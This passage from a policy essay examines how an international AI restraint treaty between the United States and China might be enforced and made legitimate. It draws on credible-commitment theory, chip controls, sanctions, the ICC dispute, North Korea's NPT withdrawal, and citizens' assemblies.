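England tried the second way after the Glorious Revolution of 1688, when Parliament replaced the king. The Crown could no longer change its agreements without Parliament's consent, and its judges became independent. Parliament represented wealthy people, who would lose money if the Crown stopped paying its debts. Government borrowing grew more than tenfold in nine years, which North and Weingast take as evidence that lenders believed the new promises.

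Historians dispute this. *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?* (2012) summarises critics who say the most important reforms came gradually before 1688, and that interest rates did not fall sharply afterwards. *1689 uncovering the world new institutionalism created* reports that rates on government bonds fell from 14 per cent in 1693 to 3 per cent in 1739, but a change that took 46 years could have many causes.

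The reasoning can still be right even if the history is more complicated. Parliament was a useful check because the people who could refuse consent would have been hurt by a broken promise. It is much less clear who in Washington or Beijing would lose out if their own government cheated on an AI treaty.

### Convincing a rival not to attack

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, study a case in which an unconvincing promise could start a war. If the United States seems likely to develop AI that outperforms people at almost everything, its rivals may fear that it will gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that it could get its way on everything and stay dominant indefinitely. They may then attack before the AI is ready. Patell and Guest doubt that such an advantage is possible, but a rival that mistakenly fears it could still go to war.

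In the model, the US government is either restrained or aggressive, and its rival doesn't know which. The US government first sends a signal, such as a public promise to respect other countries' sovereignty. The rival then decides whether to attack. If it doesn't, the US government gains its advantage and chooses whether to "trample" the rival, which means threatening its survival as a country.

If an aggressive government would gain *V* from dominating its rival and lose *m* by breaking its promise not to, it keeps the promise only when *m* is at least as large as *V*. The embarrassment of breaking a promise is probably tiny compared with the benefits of ruling the world. Spending money in advance to look peaceful doesn't help either, because the money is gone whether or not the government keeps its promise. An aggressive government would be willing to spend it to avoid being attacked, and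 then dominate its rival anyway.

AI makes it harder to hold powerful governments to the rules in two ways. The first, which Patell and Guest call the power shift problem, is that a penalty that seems enormous today may be trivial to a country that AI has made far richer and stronger. The second, the type shift problem, is that a restrained government may become aggressive, either because new leaders take over or because the existing ones change once domination is within reach.

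But the rival doesn't need certainty, so fairly weak reassurance might be enough to prevent a war. Suppose the rival would lose 100 if the United States trampled it and 30 if it attacked first. It would attack if it thought the chance of being trampled was above 30 per cent. If it thought there was only an even chance that AI would make trampling possible, it would attack only if it was more than 60 per cent sure that the US government was aggressive.

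Patell and Guest suggest four changes to American institutions:

| Measure | What it would involve | Their view of its strength |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders with a record of restraint | Appointing people who have long respected other countries' sovereignty | Perhaps weak alone, since outsiders may not see their commitment and power may change them |
| Internal rules on using AI | Writing respect for sovereignty into the rules for AI models, and auditing any removal of it | Adds minor costs to breaking the promise |
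| More open special access programmes | Telling more members of Congress about the most secret AI-derived weapons | Could reassure rivals, but could also alert them that new weapons are coming |
| Legislative control of war powers | Consulting Congress before a first strike | Makes it politically costlier to break the promise, if the law has no loopholes |

The law on war powers has large loopholes. Presidents have ordered limited attacks without asking Congress first, then reported them within 48 hours. The law normally gives them 60 days to end hostilities, but the Obama administration argued that its air strikes on Libya in 2011 didn't count as hostilities. The Trump administration likewise said it didn't need approval to bomb Iran's nuclear sites in 2025. A bill from 2014 would have required consultation before significant armed conflicts, which it defined as more than a week of combat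 by members of the armed forces. An attack by AI systems could fall outside that definition because it could end within an hour and involve no soldiers.

Covert action is even easier to hide. In extraordinary circumstances, a president can limit notice of an operation to eight leading members of Congress, and can extend that limit after 180 days. Congress could set firmer deadlines and inform more of its members.

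Even if Congress and the public knew everything, they might not object. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if the United States benefited. They do cite a survey experiment in which fear of public disapproval made such promises credible, but the respondents did not stand to gain world domination if the promise was broken.

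Patell and Guest expect that no single one of these measures would be enough. Several together might reassure a rival unsure of American intentions, but it would be much harder to reassure one convinced that the United States would gain the advantage and abuse it. For such a rival, they consider more speculative devices, such as weapons that can fire only after an enemy attacks. Rivals would need to check that the United States had no ordinary weapons in reserve, and neither side should be able to fool the sensors.

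*Demonstrating Restraint* deals with a country that already has very powerful AI and promises not to abuse it. A restraint regime would ask countries not to build such AI in the first place. This should be easier to enforce because a government that has only just started cheating is still vulnerable to the others, though they would have to detect the cheating quickly. If the regime later allowed one country to build such a system, the others would face the problem the paper describes.

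### Inspections, chips and sanctions

Wagman (2026) argues in a *Fortune* article, *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, that an agreement could work without trust if each side were confident enough that the other was also constrained. Reciprocal inspection could provide some of that confidence. If China shut American inspectors out of a data centre in Guizhou, the United States could shut Chinese inspectors out of one in Nevada. Each government would lose something it valued, without a court or an army having to impose the penalty. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a group of American, Chinese and European researchers, also suggest in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* that verification could expand what the two governments can agree on.

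The penalty is fairly weak, though. A government about to gain a large advantage from cheating might willingly give up its inspections, and the dispute would leave both sides knowing less. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out that the current US-China dialogue has no verification mechanism, so it doesn't yet offer even this penalty.

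Each government would also have to know what its own companies were doing, or it could break a treaty without realising it. *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, reports that no US federal law requires AI companies to tell the government about safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. The main US testing centre has a yearly budget of $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart. China's government has more power over its companies, but it divides oversight among several agencies, and many of the best experts work at private institutes that can't demand access to the companies' models.

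Withholding chips would be a stronger penalty for countries that import them. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the United States restricts China's access to advanced chips but allows some sales under licence, such as Nvidia's H200. The United States could withdraw those licences if China cheated, although China would keep the chips it already had. It could not use this penalty if it had already cut off all sales.

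The United States is harder to threaten in this way. It depends on Taiwanese factories and Dutch machines for its chips, but Taiwan relies on American military protection, and the Netherlands is an ally. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep many of its chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. The host would act like an escrow agent, able to seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its promise. But the US government might take the chips back by force, or become so rich from AI that losing them wouldn't matter.

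Economic sanctions have the same bias against weaker states, and powerful governments can also block them. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was designed to prevent such blocking. If a participant complained of a serious violation, UN sanctions would return automatically unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could therefore use its veto to restore sanctions but not to prevent them. Britain, France and Germany used this "snapback" in 2025. An AI treaty could suspend chip deliveries after a complaint unless the council voted to continue them. But a malicious complaint could do a lot of damage, and the United States could still keep its own factories running.

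### Would governments use force?

*Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, an essay from the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is more optimistic about compliance. It argues that leaders who understood superintelligence would see building it as suicide, and would sincerely keep the treaty and help enforce it. If one leader disagreed, an alliance of great powers could warn that it would treat the project as a threat to its members' lives and use force if necessary. The essay cites the June 2025 US strike on Iran as a precedent.

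If all leaders believed that superintelligence would kill everyone, the treaty would largely enforce itself, since nobody would gain by building it. But a leader who believed this could still cheat. To leave a margin of safety, the MIRI draft bans training far below the level at which anyone expects superintelligence. A government might think that going slightly over the limit was safe, and use the resulting model to break its rival's codes. According to the essay, even North Korea hasn't used its nuclear weapons, because there would be no winners. But nuclear weapons deter attacks without anyone firing them, while a government has to run a forbidden AI model to benefit from it.

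The strikes on Iran are also a poor precedent. They left inspectors unable to account for Iran's enriched uranium, and Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. If China found an illegal American data centre, bombing it could start a nuclear war, so the US government might reasonably doubt that China would do it. Threats of force could therefore be convincing against Iran or Brazil, but not against the US or China, which have the most advanced AI.

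Sabotage carries a lower risk of war. A cyberattack that damaged a site's cooling system might delay a training run for weeks without killing anyone. But the victim might not know who did it or why, and could mistake it for the start of a larger attack. Saboteurs acting on bad intelligence might disable a hospital's computers. Before using either method, governments would at least need a direct line to the accused government and an inspection that could quickly settle the facts.

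### North Korea leaves the nuclear treaty

A state can also escape a treaty's rules by withdrawing. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, lets a member leave with three months' notice if the member itself decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. It announced its withdrawal in March 1993, after inspectors challenged its account of its plutonium, but suspended the decision a day before it would have taken effect. The following year, it agreed to freeze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and two civilian reactors. That deal collapsed in 2002, when the United States accused the country of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December and announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the treaty. It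 claimed it only had to give one more day's notice, since it had used up the rest of the notice period in 1993.

The Security Council did not impose sanctions over North Korea's nuclear programme until the country tested a bomb in October 2006, and the sanctions have not persuaded it to disarm. If a poor and isolated country could withstand them, the United States or China surely could. The United States has also left treaties legally and without punishment, including, in 2002, the treaty limiting missile defences. More recently it withdrew from the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization, as Human Rights Watch's *US Sanctions on ICC Put Global Justice at Risk* (2026) notes.

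Neither the United States nor China would be likely to join an AI treaty that it could never leave. But the treaty could require a departing member to disable or hand over any chips it had received under the treaty before its withdrawal took effect, and to keep inspectors in place until then. Otherwise a government could join, build up a stock of chips, and then leave. Such a rule would do little to restrain the United States and China, which make chips or could seize them, unless the chips had working locks.

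### Governments against the International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague shows what powerful governments may do to an institution that tries to judge them. It prosecutes individuals for war crimes, genocide and other grave crimes. It has 125 member states, but the United States, China, Russia and Israel are not among them. The court can still charge their citizens with crimes committed on the territory of a member, or of another country that has accepted its authority. It has used this power to issue arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and Russia's president, Vladimir Putin. In Putin's case, Ukraine had accepted the court's authority before it became a member.

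The International Criminal Court has no police force. Tajikistan was a member with a legal duty to arrest Putin, but he visited twice without being arrested. Human Rights Watch's *ICC* (2026) reports that Tajikistan gave notice in November 2026 that it was leaving the court. The court has done better where governments cooperate. The trial of Rodrigo Duterte, the former president of the Philippines, opened on November 30.

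The US government has gone well beyond refusing to cooperate with the International Criminal Court (ICC). It sanctioned individual judges and prosecutors, including the court's president, Tomoko Akane, in August 2026. On October 9 it extended the sanctions to the whole court and gave American companies six months to end their dealings with it. "Either the ICC will end its threats, or we will end the ICC," said the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, according to Gulf News' *US sanctions on ICC*.

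These sanctions work even outside the United States, because foreign banks fear losing access to the American financial system. Infokava's *ICC under US sanctions* (2026) reports that the court has replaced Microsoft software, dropped a French insurer and given its staff some of their 2026 pay early. Diplomats have discussed asking the European Central Bank to handle the court's money. A project to provide medical care for victims fell more than a year behind because a partner organisation pulled out.

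Some member states have considered giving in to US pressure. Diplomats have circulated ideas that include ending the court's power to prosecute sitting heads of state. Two-thirds of members would have to approve such a change, which would then need ratification, so it couldn't happen quickly. Seven countries decided to leave within a year, although Human Rights Watch cautions that US pressure doesn't explain every departure.

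Rubio mainly argues that the court is pursuing officials whose governments never consented to its authority (Massoud, 2026, *US sanctions imposed on ICC president and senior lawyer*). An AI regime that the United States had joined would avoid this objection at first. But under the MIRI draft, countries that had never joined would face sanctions and perhaps force, so the United States would be imposing authority on other countries without their consent, which it refuses to accept for itself.

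Russia and China share the United States' view of the court. On November 19, 2026, the three countries' presidents declared that state consent and officials' immunity were "of paramount importance", and that the court and "other similar bodies" must not abuse their jurisdiction, according to Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). The three governments would probably object strongly to an AI tribunal that could prosecute their ministers for an illegal training run.

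In *Enforcing an AI Moratorium* (2025), Pearce suggests that an AI treaty could learn from the International Criminal Court, because the court enforces international law against individuals, and private companies will probably do most AI development. He recommends copying the court's principle of complementarity, under which it acts only when a country is unwilling or unable to prosecute. This might work well for a rogue company in a country whose government wanted to stop it, but it wouldn't help much if the government was behind the project.

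An AI agency could also protect itself from some of the pressure that the International Criminal Court (ICC) has faced. It could keep its money in several central banks, avoid depending on one country's software, and meet where no member could refuse visas to its officials. The court's members had to move their 2026 assembly from New York to The Hague partly because of US sanctions and visa restrictions, according to the ICC's *Twenty-fifth session of the Assembly of States Parties* (2026). An institution protected from outsiders can still hold its own officials accountable. In July 2026, during this dispute, the members removed the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, for serious misconduct.

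### Can a country's own institutions restrain it?

Outsiders have so little power over the strongest governments that the people inside those countries matter more. A domestic court can order a president to obey the law without risking a nuclear war. MLex's *International Criminal Court sanctioned by US as judges fight blacklisting* reports that three ICC judges are suing the US government over the sanctions. Human rights groups have also sued. These lawsuits may fail, but a comparable suit against the Chinese leadership would have little hope of a fair hearing.

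Domestic institutions would be most useful if legislators turned the treaty into ordinary law. If unauthorised training above 10^24 FLOP were a crime in the United States, prosecutors could charge a company's executives, and the law could protect an engineer who reported an illegal run. A president couldn't repeal the law alone. Congress could also forbid a president to leave the treaty without its consent, as it did for NATO in 2023. But the courts might refuse to enforce that rule. In 1979 the Supreme Court declined to decide whether President Carter could end a defence treaty with Taiwan on his own.

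Secrecy would weaken all these checks. Journalists can't report on a military training run they haven't heard about, and voters can't punish the government for it. Legislators might learn about it and keep quiet because they wanted their country to win. They would be more likely to object if breaking the treaty hurt people they represented, as a default on the king's debts hurt members of Parliament. If a violation automatically stopped foreign sales of American chips and AI services, for example, companies and their workers would have a reason to press the government to comply.

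These institutions can also decay through democratic backsliding, in which elected leaders gradually weaken the courts, press and elections that could remove them. After 2010, Hungary's government under Viktor Orbán rewrote the constitution, filled the constitutional court with its own choices and helped its allies buy much of the press. Its parliamentary majority let it do much of this legally.

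Even a small yearly risk that a democracy will lose its effective checks adds up over a long treaty. If the risk were 2 per cent a year, a democracy would have about a 67 per cent chance of keeping its checks for 20 years. Three democracies with independent risks would have only a 30 per cent chance of all keeping theirs. A treaty that required fewer inspections of democracies would therefore become more dangerous with time, and its other members might argue for years about whether a powerful ally was still a democracy. It would be safer to inspect every country as if its domestic checks might fail.

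### Should authoritarian governments be members?

The best argument for including China is that it has some of the world's most advanced AI companies. A treaty without it would either leave those companies free to overtake everyone who had stopped, or require the other members to coerce a nuclear power. As a member, China would have to admit inspectors. Its government could also restrain its companies quickly if it chose to, without waiting for a divided legislature.

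Authoritarian governments can keep agreements that others can check. Under a treaty signed in 1987, American and Soviet inspectors verified the destruction of nearly 2,700 missiles, even though the Soviet Union had no independent courts when it signed. But the United States later accused Russia of building a missile that the treaty prohibited, and withdrew from it in 2019. The inspections had ended in 2001, so nobody could use them to settle the dispute.

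One argument against including authoritarian governments is that they could more easily hide violations. A Chinese engineer who reported an illegal project would have little protection against the state, and there would be no opposition party or free newspaper to take up the case. Membership would also give the government a respectable excuse for tracking researchers, and a vote on what people in freer countries may build. Democracies might copy its surveillance methods to show that they were enforcing the treaty equally well.

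The case for including China seems stronger, at least for limits on chips and large training runs, which inspectors can check without relying on Chinese courts. But membership need not give a government every power in the regime. China could have the same right as the United States to inspect data centres without being able to add a foreign scientist to a list of dangerous researchers or demand to see her private messages. The same limits should apply to the United States, since a future American government might want to use those powers too.

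## What say should the public have?

The American and Chinese governments could agree to all of those limits without asking anyone who would live under the treaty. The treaty would be valid under international law, but the regime might still lack legitimacy, meaning the right to rule and not just the power to do so.

The American public and its government already disagree about how fast AI should move. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls in which between 55 and 77 per cent of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. The Trump administration has rejected calls for a slowdown. However, the pollsters asked different questions, and someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may still oppose allowing Chinese inspectors into the United States.

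Elections settle such disagreements slowly, because voters have to choose a party's whole programme at once. The Democrats won large majorities in Congress in November 2026, and Wiblin writes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that AI was perhaps the fourth or fifth most important reason for the backlash against the government. But President Trump can veto any AI bill, and overriding him takes the votes of 67 senators and 290 representatives.

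### When does a global body have the right to rule?

*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) offers a standard for deciding what say the public should have. It distinguishes having the right to rule from being widely believed to have it. An agency with good publicity could be popular without having that right.

Buchanan and Keohane argue that the consent of governments is not enough to make an international institution legitimate. A dictator who rules without his people's consent has no legitimacy to pass on to it. Requiring every state's consent in order to protect weak countries from strong ones would let any tyrant deny legitimacy to a valuable institution. They add that weak countries generally have more to fear from powerful states acting outside institutions than inside them.

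The consent of democracies counts for more, and they presume that a body without it is illegitimate. But a small democracy may have no real choice about joining if staying out would ruin its economy. Voters also have little influence over decisions made by officials several steps removed from them. And democratic governments answer to their own citizens, so they may neglect everyone else. A worldwide democracy would in theory solve this, but no global public exists to debate common problems, and many of the states it would include are not democratic.

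Buchanan and Keohane therefore propose three tests of what an institution does:

| Test | What it requires | How an AI agency might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal moral acceptability | It doesn't persist in violating the least controversial human rights | It helps governments imprison researchers without trial |
| Comparative benefit | It provides benefits that people couldn't otherwise get, and no practical alternative would do much better | A larger council could catch more violations just as quickly |
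| Institutional integrity | Its conduct broadly matches its own rules and goals | It bans large training runs but exempts its members' laboratories |

The first test is fairly weak. The rights that Buchanan and Keohane treat as uncontroversial include physical security, freedom from slavery and enough to live on. An agency could read thousands of researchers' private messages without clearly violating any of these.

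An institution can also fail one or two of the tests and still be legitimate if it has the means and the will to improve and the alternative is bad enough. This exception is dangerous in a restraint regime because officials could always say that the alternative was human extinction. They should at least have to show what they are doing to correct the failure.

Outsiders usually can't tell whether an institution passes these tests, so Buchanan and Keohane also require openness. Officials must give public reasons for their most important decisions and release enough information for journalists, researchers and campaigners to challenge them. Outsiders must also be able to dispute whom the institution answers to and what standards it must meet.

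If officials persistently refuse to release information, the public should presume that the institution is illegitimate, much as a buyer distrusts a seller who won't let a mechanic examine a used car. Openness can also deter misconduct when many outsiders each know a little, because officials can't predict who will combine those details and discover what they did. An AI agency that kept its technical files secret would lose much of this protection. Buchanan and Keohane accept that some secrecy may be warranted, but those who want it should have to justify it.

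Their standard might still be too lenient for a restraint regime. They wrote about bodies such as the World Trade Organization, which generally use no force and need states' consent for their major actions. Under the MIRI draft, members could sanction or even attack a country that had never joined. That power is closer to a government's, so it probably needs a stronger justification.

### Landemore's proposal

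Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, wants ordinary people to decide how fast advanced AI develops. She wrote *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) with Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador. The essay begins with the question of why companies and governments keep racing when many of their leaders say they would like to slow down.

She compares their situation to a stag hunt. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to catch a hare alone. Everyone would rather share the stag, so a hunter chases the hare only if he stops trusting the others to stay.

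Suppose two governments would each gain 10 from slowing AI development together. A government that raced would gain 6 whatever the other did, and one that slowed down alone would gain nothing. Each should slow down if it thinks there is more than a 60 per cent chance that the other will too. Landemore argues that they could get this confidence from verification and a witness that all sides believed. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit independent evaluators, but a rival government has little reason to trust evaluators who are engaged by the companies and use the companies' definitions of risk. She proposes instead a citizens' assembly, representing humanity's diversity and independent of both the AI companies and national governments.

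This depends on the governments preferring a shared slowdown to winning. If racing while the other slowed down were worth 12, each would race even if it were certain the other would stop. An assembly might reassure a government that feared superintelligence, but it couldn't do much about one that expected to use superintelligence to rule the world. The assembly would also need inspectors to report what was happening inside the data centres.

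A month earlier, Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* had set out a way of building up to a global assembly. AI companies would first use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should do and what it should never do. AI models would combine the answers into a draft constitution for AI within months, and people from different countries would then discuss and revise the draft online. Finally, local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, would send their conclusions to a global assembly, which could accept, amend or replace the text. Landemore would like the United Nations to convene the global assembly so that the companies don't end up owning the process.

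The constitution would have no legal force. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which campaigners and governments often cite even though no court can enforce it. She hopes countries that ignored the constitution would lose their reputation and perhaps access to chips. So the assembly in this plan could influence a restraint agency's rules but couldn't shut down a data centre.

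### Choosing people by lot

Citizens' assemblies usually choose their members by lot, or sortition. Organisers write to a large random sample of people to ask if they would take part. They then hold a second lottery among the volunteers, with quotas for characteristics such as age, sex, region and education. If 60 per cent of the volunteers had degrees but only 30 per cent of the population did, the organisers of a 100-person assembly would draw 30 graduates and 70 others. The quotas can't correct for everything. People who distrust the government, for example, may be less likely to volunteer, and censuses don't measure distrust.

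The members then hear from experts and campaigners, discuss the question in small groups and vote on recommendations. By November 2021 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) had counted almost 600 such assemblies, according to DemNext's *AI governance*.

A minority is unlikely to win control of an assembly by luck if members are chosen by lottery, especially if the assembly is large. If 35 per cent of the public held some view, they would have about a 5 per cent chance of getting a majority in a truly random assembly of 20 people, but less than a 0.1 per cent chance in one of 100. A global assembly of 100, drawn in proportion to population, would have on average about 18 people from India, 17 from China and four from the United States. Kenya would have about an even chance of having no members.

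Claudia Chwalisz, founder of DemNext, which promotes citizens' assemblies, argues in Denizen's *Citizens assemblies* that choosing members by lottery also removes the pressure to raise campaign money and win re-election. But the hope of re-election can restrain officials too, as it seems to have done for Brazilian mayors. An assembly's size does more to protect it from corruption. If a company had to bribe 51 members, and each had an independent 5 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be about 93 per cent.

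### What happened to the recommendations

Ireland has the best-known successes. Its Constitutional Convention had 66 randomly chosen citizens, 33 politicians and a chair. In 2013, 79 per cent of the members who voted supported same-sex marriage, and 62 per cent of voters approved it in a referendum two years later. A later assembly of 99 citizens and a judge considered abortion, which the constitution almost completely prohibited. In 2017, 64 per cent of the members who voted supported allowing it without restriction as to reasons. The next year, 66 per cent of voters in a referendum supported removing the ban.

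The similar percentages suggest that the assembly represented the public well on abortion, though they don't show that it changed anyone's mind. Assemblies and voters have disagreed on other subjects. The convention wanted to lower the minimum age for presidential candidates, but 73 per cent of voters rejected the government's proposal to do so. In 2024 voters also rejected two changes on family and care that followed another assembly's recommendations, although the government had altered the wording.

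France's Citizens' Convention for Climate had less control over what happened to its proposals. Its 150 members spent nine months working out how to cut greenhouse gas emissions fairly and produced 149 proposals. President Macron had promised to pass them on "without filter", but he rejected three immediately, and the government weakened many others. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, an essay in favour of citizens' assemblies, claims that France implemented more than 60 per cent of the proposals. The members rated the government's response 3.3 out of 10 on average. The gap may be largely because the 60 per cent figure includes weakened proposals.

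International assemblies have had even less influence. In 2021 the Global Assembly brought together 100 people from 49 countries online. Its organisers chose locations by a lottery that favoured populated areas, and local groups recruited candidates nearby. As Democracy Without Borders notes, the assembly met alongside that year's UN climate conference, and the UN Secretary-General endorsed it. But it had no formal part in the negotiations, so governments were free to ignore its declaration.

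*Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) describes the European Union's Conference on the Future of Europe, which had official backing and included four panels of 200 randomly chosen citizens. Some of the conference's proposals needed changes to the EU's treaties. On the day it ended, 13 member governments warned against rushing into such changes.

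Taiwan used an assembly for a narrower problem, fraudulent advertisements that often contained AI-made fakes. According to Tang, then the digital minister, the government texted 200,000 random numbers in 2024 to ask what to do, and then chose 447 people to deliberate online in groups of ten. That July, parliament passed a law requiring online platforms to verify who was paying for advertisements. The assembly probably helped, but fake advertisements were unpopular anyway, and the government wanted to act.

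Companies have consulted the public about AI too. In 2023 Anthropic asked roughly 1,000 Americans for principles and trained a model on them. Landemore reports that this model was less biased in some respects than the standard version. Over one week in 2025, Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 of its users in 159 countries. The users never met or voted on anything, so this was closer to a survey than an assembly. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for its models, written by a small internal team with help from a few outside experts. Landemore complains that the public had no part in it.

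In 2026 a campaign called Citizens' Track on AI was trying to give community assemblies and a global deliberation a permanent place in international AI governance. It sent recommendations to the UN in July, after the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. In September it was still working out how community assemblies on AI should run. So the evidence about assemblies on abortion and climate is much better than the evidence about assemblies on advanced AI.

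### Could the public handle this job?

Most people don't know how to assess a training run, and an assembly that met at weekends could not respond to an escaped AI agent. But ordinary people have made sensible decisions about dangerous research before. According to Observer's *When the Future Came to City Hall* (2026), in 1976 Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked a board of residents whether Harvard should be allowed to build a laboratory for combining DNA from different species. The board included a nurse, a nun and an engineer. After months of hearings, they recommended safeguards much like those that leading scientists had proposed, and the research went ahead. Because the city had appointed the board's members, this is better evidence for involving non-experts than for choosing them by lottery.

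*What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests a sensible way to divide the work between citizens and specialists. An assembly could say beforehand how much risk the public would accept and what officials may do in an emergency. Specialists would diagnose the emergency and respond to it. Afterwards, an assembly could judge whether the officials had stayed within their limits. In a restraint regime, engineers would have to estimate the chance that a cancer research exemption would lead to catastrophe, and citizens might decide that one in 10,000 was too high.

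Whoever chooses the question and the speakers could steer the answer. If a government asked only how to enforce a ban fairly, the members would never discuss whether the ban should exist. *World citizen assembly about AI announcement*, another forum post, predicts that some governments will resist inviting speakers who warn about AI's dangers, but that they would find it harder to refuse a speaker the members had asked for. The members should also be able to reword the question, and companies and critics of the regime should each be able to nominate some speakers.

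Someone could also tamper with the lottery. In 2018 Ireland's assembly removed seven members after learning that a recruiter had found them through acquaintances. Organisers of an AI assembly could let observers watch the draw and interview a sample of members about how they were recruited. AI tools could also distort the outcome, because many people would see only a model's summary of each other's answers. Landemore cites an *Economist* investigation in which the answers of 25 leading models often reflected more extreme values than those of the average person in any of 88 countries. She suggests using several models and having people correct the results. In Taiwan, AI was used only to facilitate, and participants had to persuade the nine others at their table before an idea could advance.

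Members who come from repressive countries would be much harder to protect. A Chinese member who criticised her government could lose her job or put her family in danger, even if the assembly met in Geneva. Secret ballots and anonymous speech would help, but secret police might still find out who she was. If all 17 Chinese members of the global assembly voted as their government wanted, the other side would need 51 of the remaining 83 votes, or about 61 per cent, to win. Excluding them would be worse, since it would deny a sixth of humanity representation for what their government might do. The assembly could publish the results with and without votes from countries where members faced serious threats, to show whether those votes had changed the outcome.

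Even a free and well-informed assembly may achieve nothing if governments ignore it. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance* includes warnings that online consultations can attract many participants without giving them real influence. A government could then cite the consultation as proof that the public had agreed.

Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, shows how an assembly could have influence without being able to pass laws. He proposes a council of 100 randomly selected Americans who would train for three months and then serve for two years. They would choose three sets of principles for AI models. Companies could refuse to follow any of them, but the federal government would buy only models that followed one. A government testing centre would assess the candidate sets of principles and help prepare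 the training, so it could still influence the council's choice.

A restraint regime could treat an assembly's recommendations like those of the UN's sanctions Ombudsperson. A recommendation, for example on how much risk an exemption may carry, would take effect unless the council unanimously rejected it and published its reasons. The United States and China, as the council's only members, might well agree to reject anything inconvenient, but they would have to do so publicly.

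### Watched without a vote

People in most countries would have much less influence over the regime than over their own governments. According to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), the United States has roughly 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 per cent and the European Union about 5 per cent. That leaves about 5 per cent for all other countries. Under the MIRI draft, an Indian company would need American and Chinese approval for a medium-sized training run, even if India had no seat on the council.

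People outside the two powers already complain about this. The European campaign group Eumans, in Eunews' *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026), objects to a handful of companies and two governments setting the terms for such an important technology. IPS Journal notes that when the Security Council discussed AI in September 2026, nobody except the representatives of member countries spoke from the Global South or civil society.

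An unequal regime may also be unstable. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty allows only five of its members to have nuclear weapons. India called the treaty discriminatory, refused to sign it, and tested nuclear devices in 1974 and 1998. In 2008 the countries that control nuclear exports agreed to trade with India anyway. A government excluded from the AI council could conclude that it would get more respect by building forbidden models than by obeying. Representation might not persuade India to take part, though. The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on* points out that India didn't sign the September call for oversight of advanced AI.

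Giving every country an equal vote would create a different kind of unfairness. *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance* (Lefkowitz, 2016) discusses the philosopher Thomas Christiano's argument that equal votes are unjust when people have very different amounts at stake. A limit on chip factories would hurt Taiwan's economy far more than Fiji's. But if a bad decision could kill everyone, Fijians have as much to lose as Americans, so neither wealth nor computing power is a good measure of what is at stake. Lefkowitz also considers the view that unequal stakes matter less when states are free to stay out of an agreement, but that wouldn't excuse a restraint regime that punished countries for staying out.

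The International Atomic Energy Agency's 35-member board is a compromise. Thirteen seats go to countries with advanced nuclear technology, chosen so that every region has at least one, and the agency's member countries elect the other 22 from different regions. An AI council could similarly reserve seats for Africa, Latin America and other regions. This would guarantee each region a vote, but a country holding a seat, such as Brazil, wouldn't necessarily represent the interests of a neighbor such as Bolivia.

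Rotation would give more countries a turn, but they might wait a long time. If 190 countries shared ten seats with two-year terms, each would serve about once every 38 years. More than fifty UN members have never been on the Security Council. Without permanent expert staff who worked for them rather than for the agency, new members would have to rely on the great powers for technical advice.

Neither kind of seat would help much if the United States and China kept their vetoes. IPS Journal describes a useful rule from the OECD's anti-bribery convention, under which an assessment of a country needs the approval of every member except one. A country can't block criticism of itself on its own, but it could with one ally's help.

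Individuals and companies need a way to complain even when their governments have votes. Since 1993, people who believe a World Bank project has harmed them have been able to ask the Bank's Inspection Panel to investigate. After the panel's first case, the Bank withdrew from a large dam project in Nepal. But the panel can't award compensation, and it examines only whether the Bank followed its own policies, so it can't help someone harmed by a policy the Bank followed correctly.

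An independent ombudsman could go further by investigating without waiting for a complaint and recommending changes to the rules themselves.

| Remedy | What it offers countries and people outside the two powers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved seats | A permanent vote for each region | One government may not represent its neighbours |
| Rotating membership | A vote for more countries over time | Long waits and inexperienced members |
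| Complaint procedure | A hearing for people whom a decision has harmed | Usually comes after the harm and leaves the rules alone |
| Independent ombudsman | Investigations that a weak or frightened victim couldn't start | Governments may withhold files or ignore recommendations |

Seats would best protect against unfair rules, such as a self-serving limit on chip factories. An ombudsman would be more useful to a Kenyan hospital whose rented computers stopped working after the agency shut down a foreign data centre. The hospital might not know the agency was responsible, so the ombudsman would need direct access to the record of every shutdown and enough staff to find out who had depended on the site.

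## How would the powers be ended or relaxed?

An ombudsman might get the Kenyan hospital its computers back, but the agency would still have the power to shut down other data centres. Supporters of a restraint regime usually describe such powers as temporary, lasting until people know how to build advanced AI safely. Whoever judges when that has happened would therefore decide how long the regime lasts.

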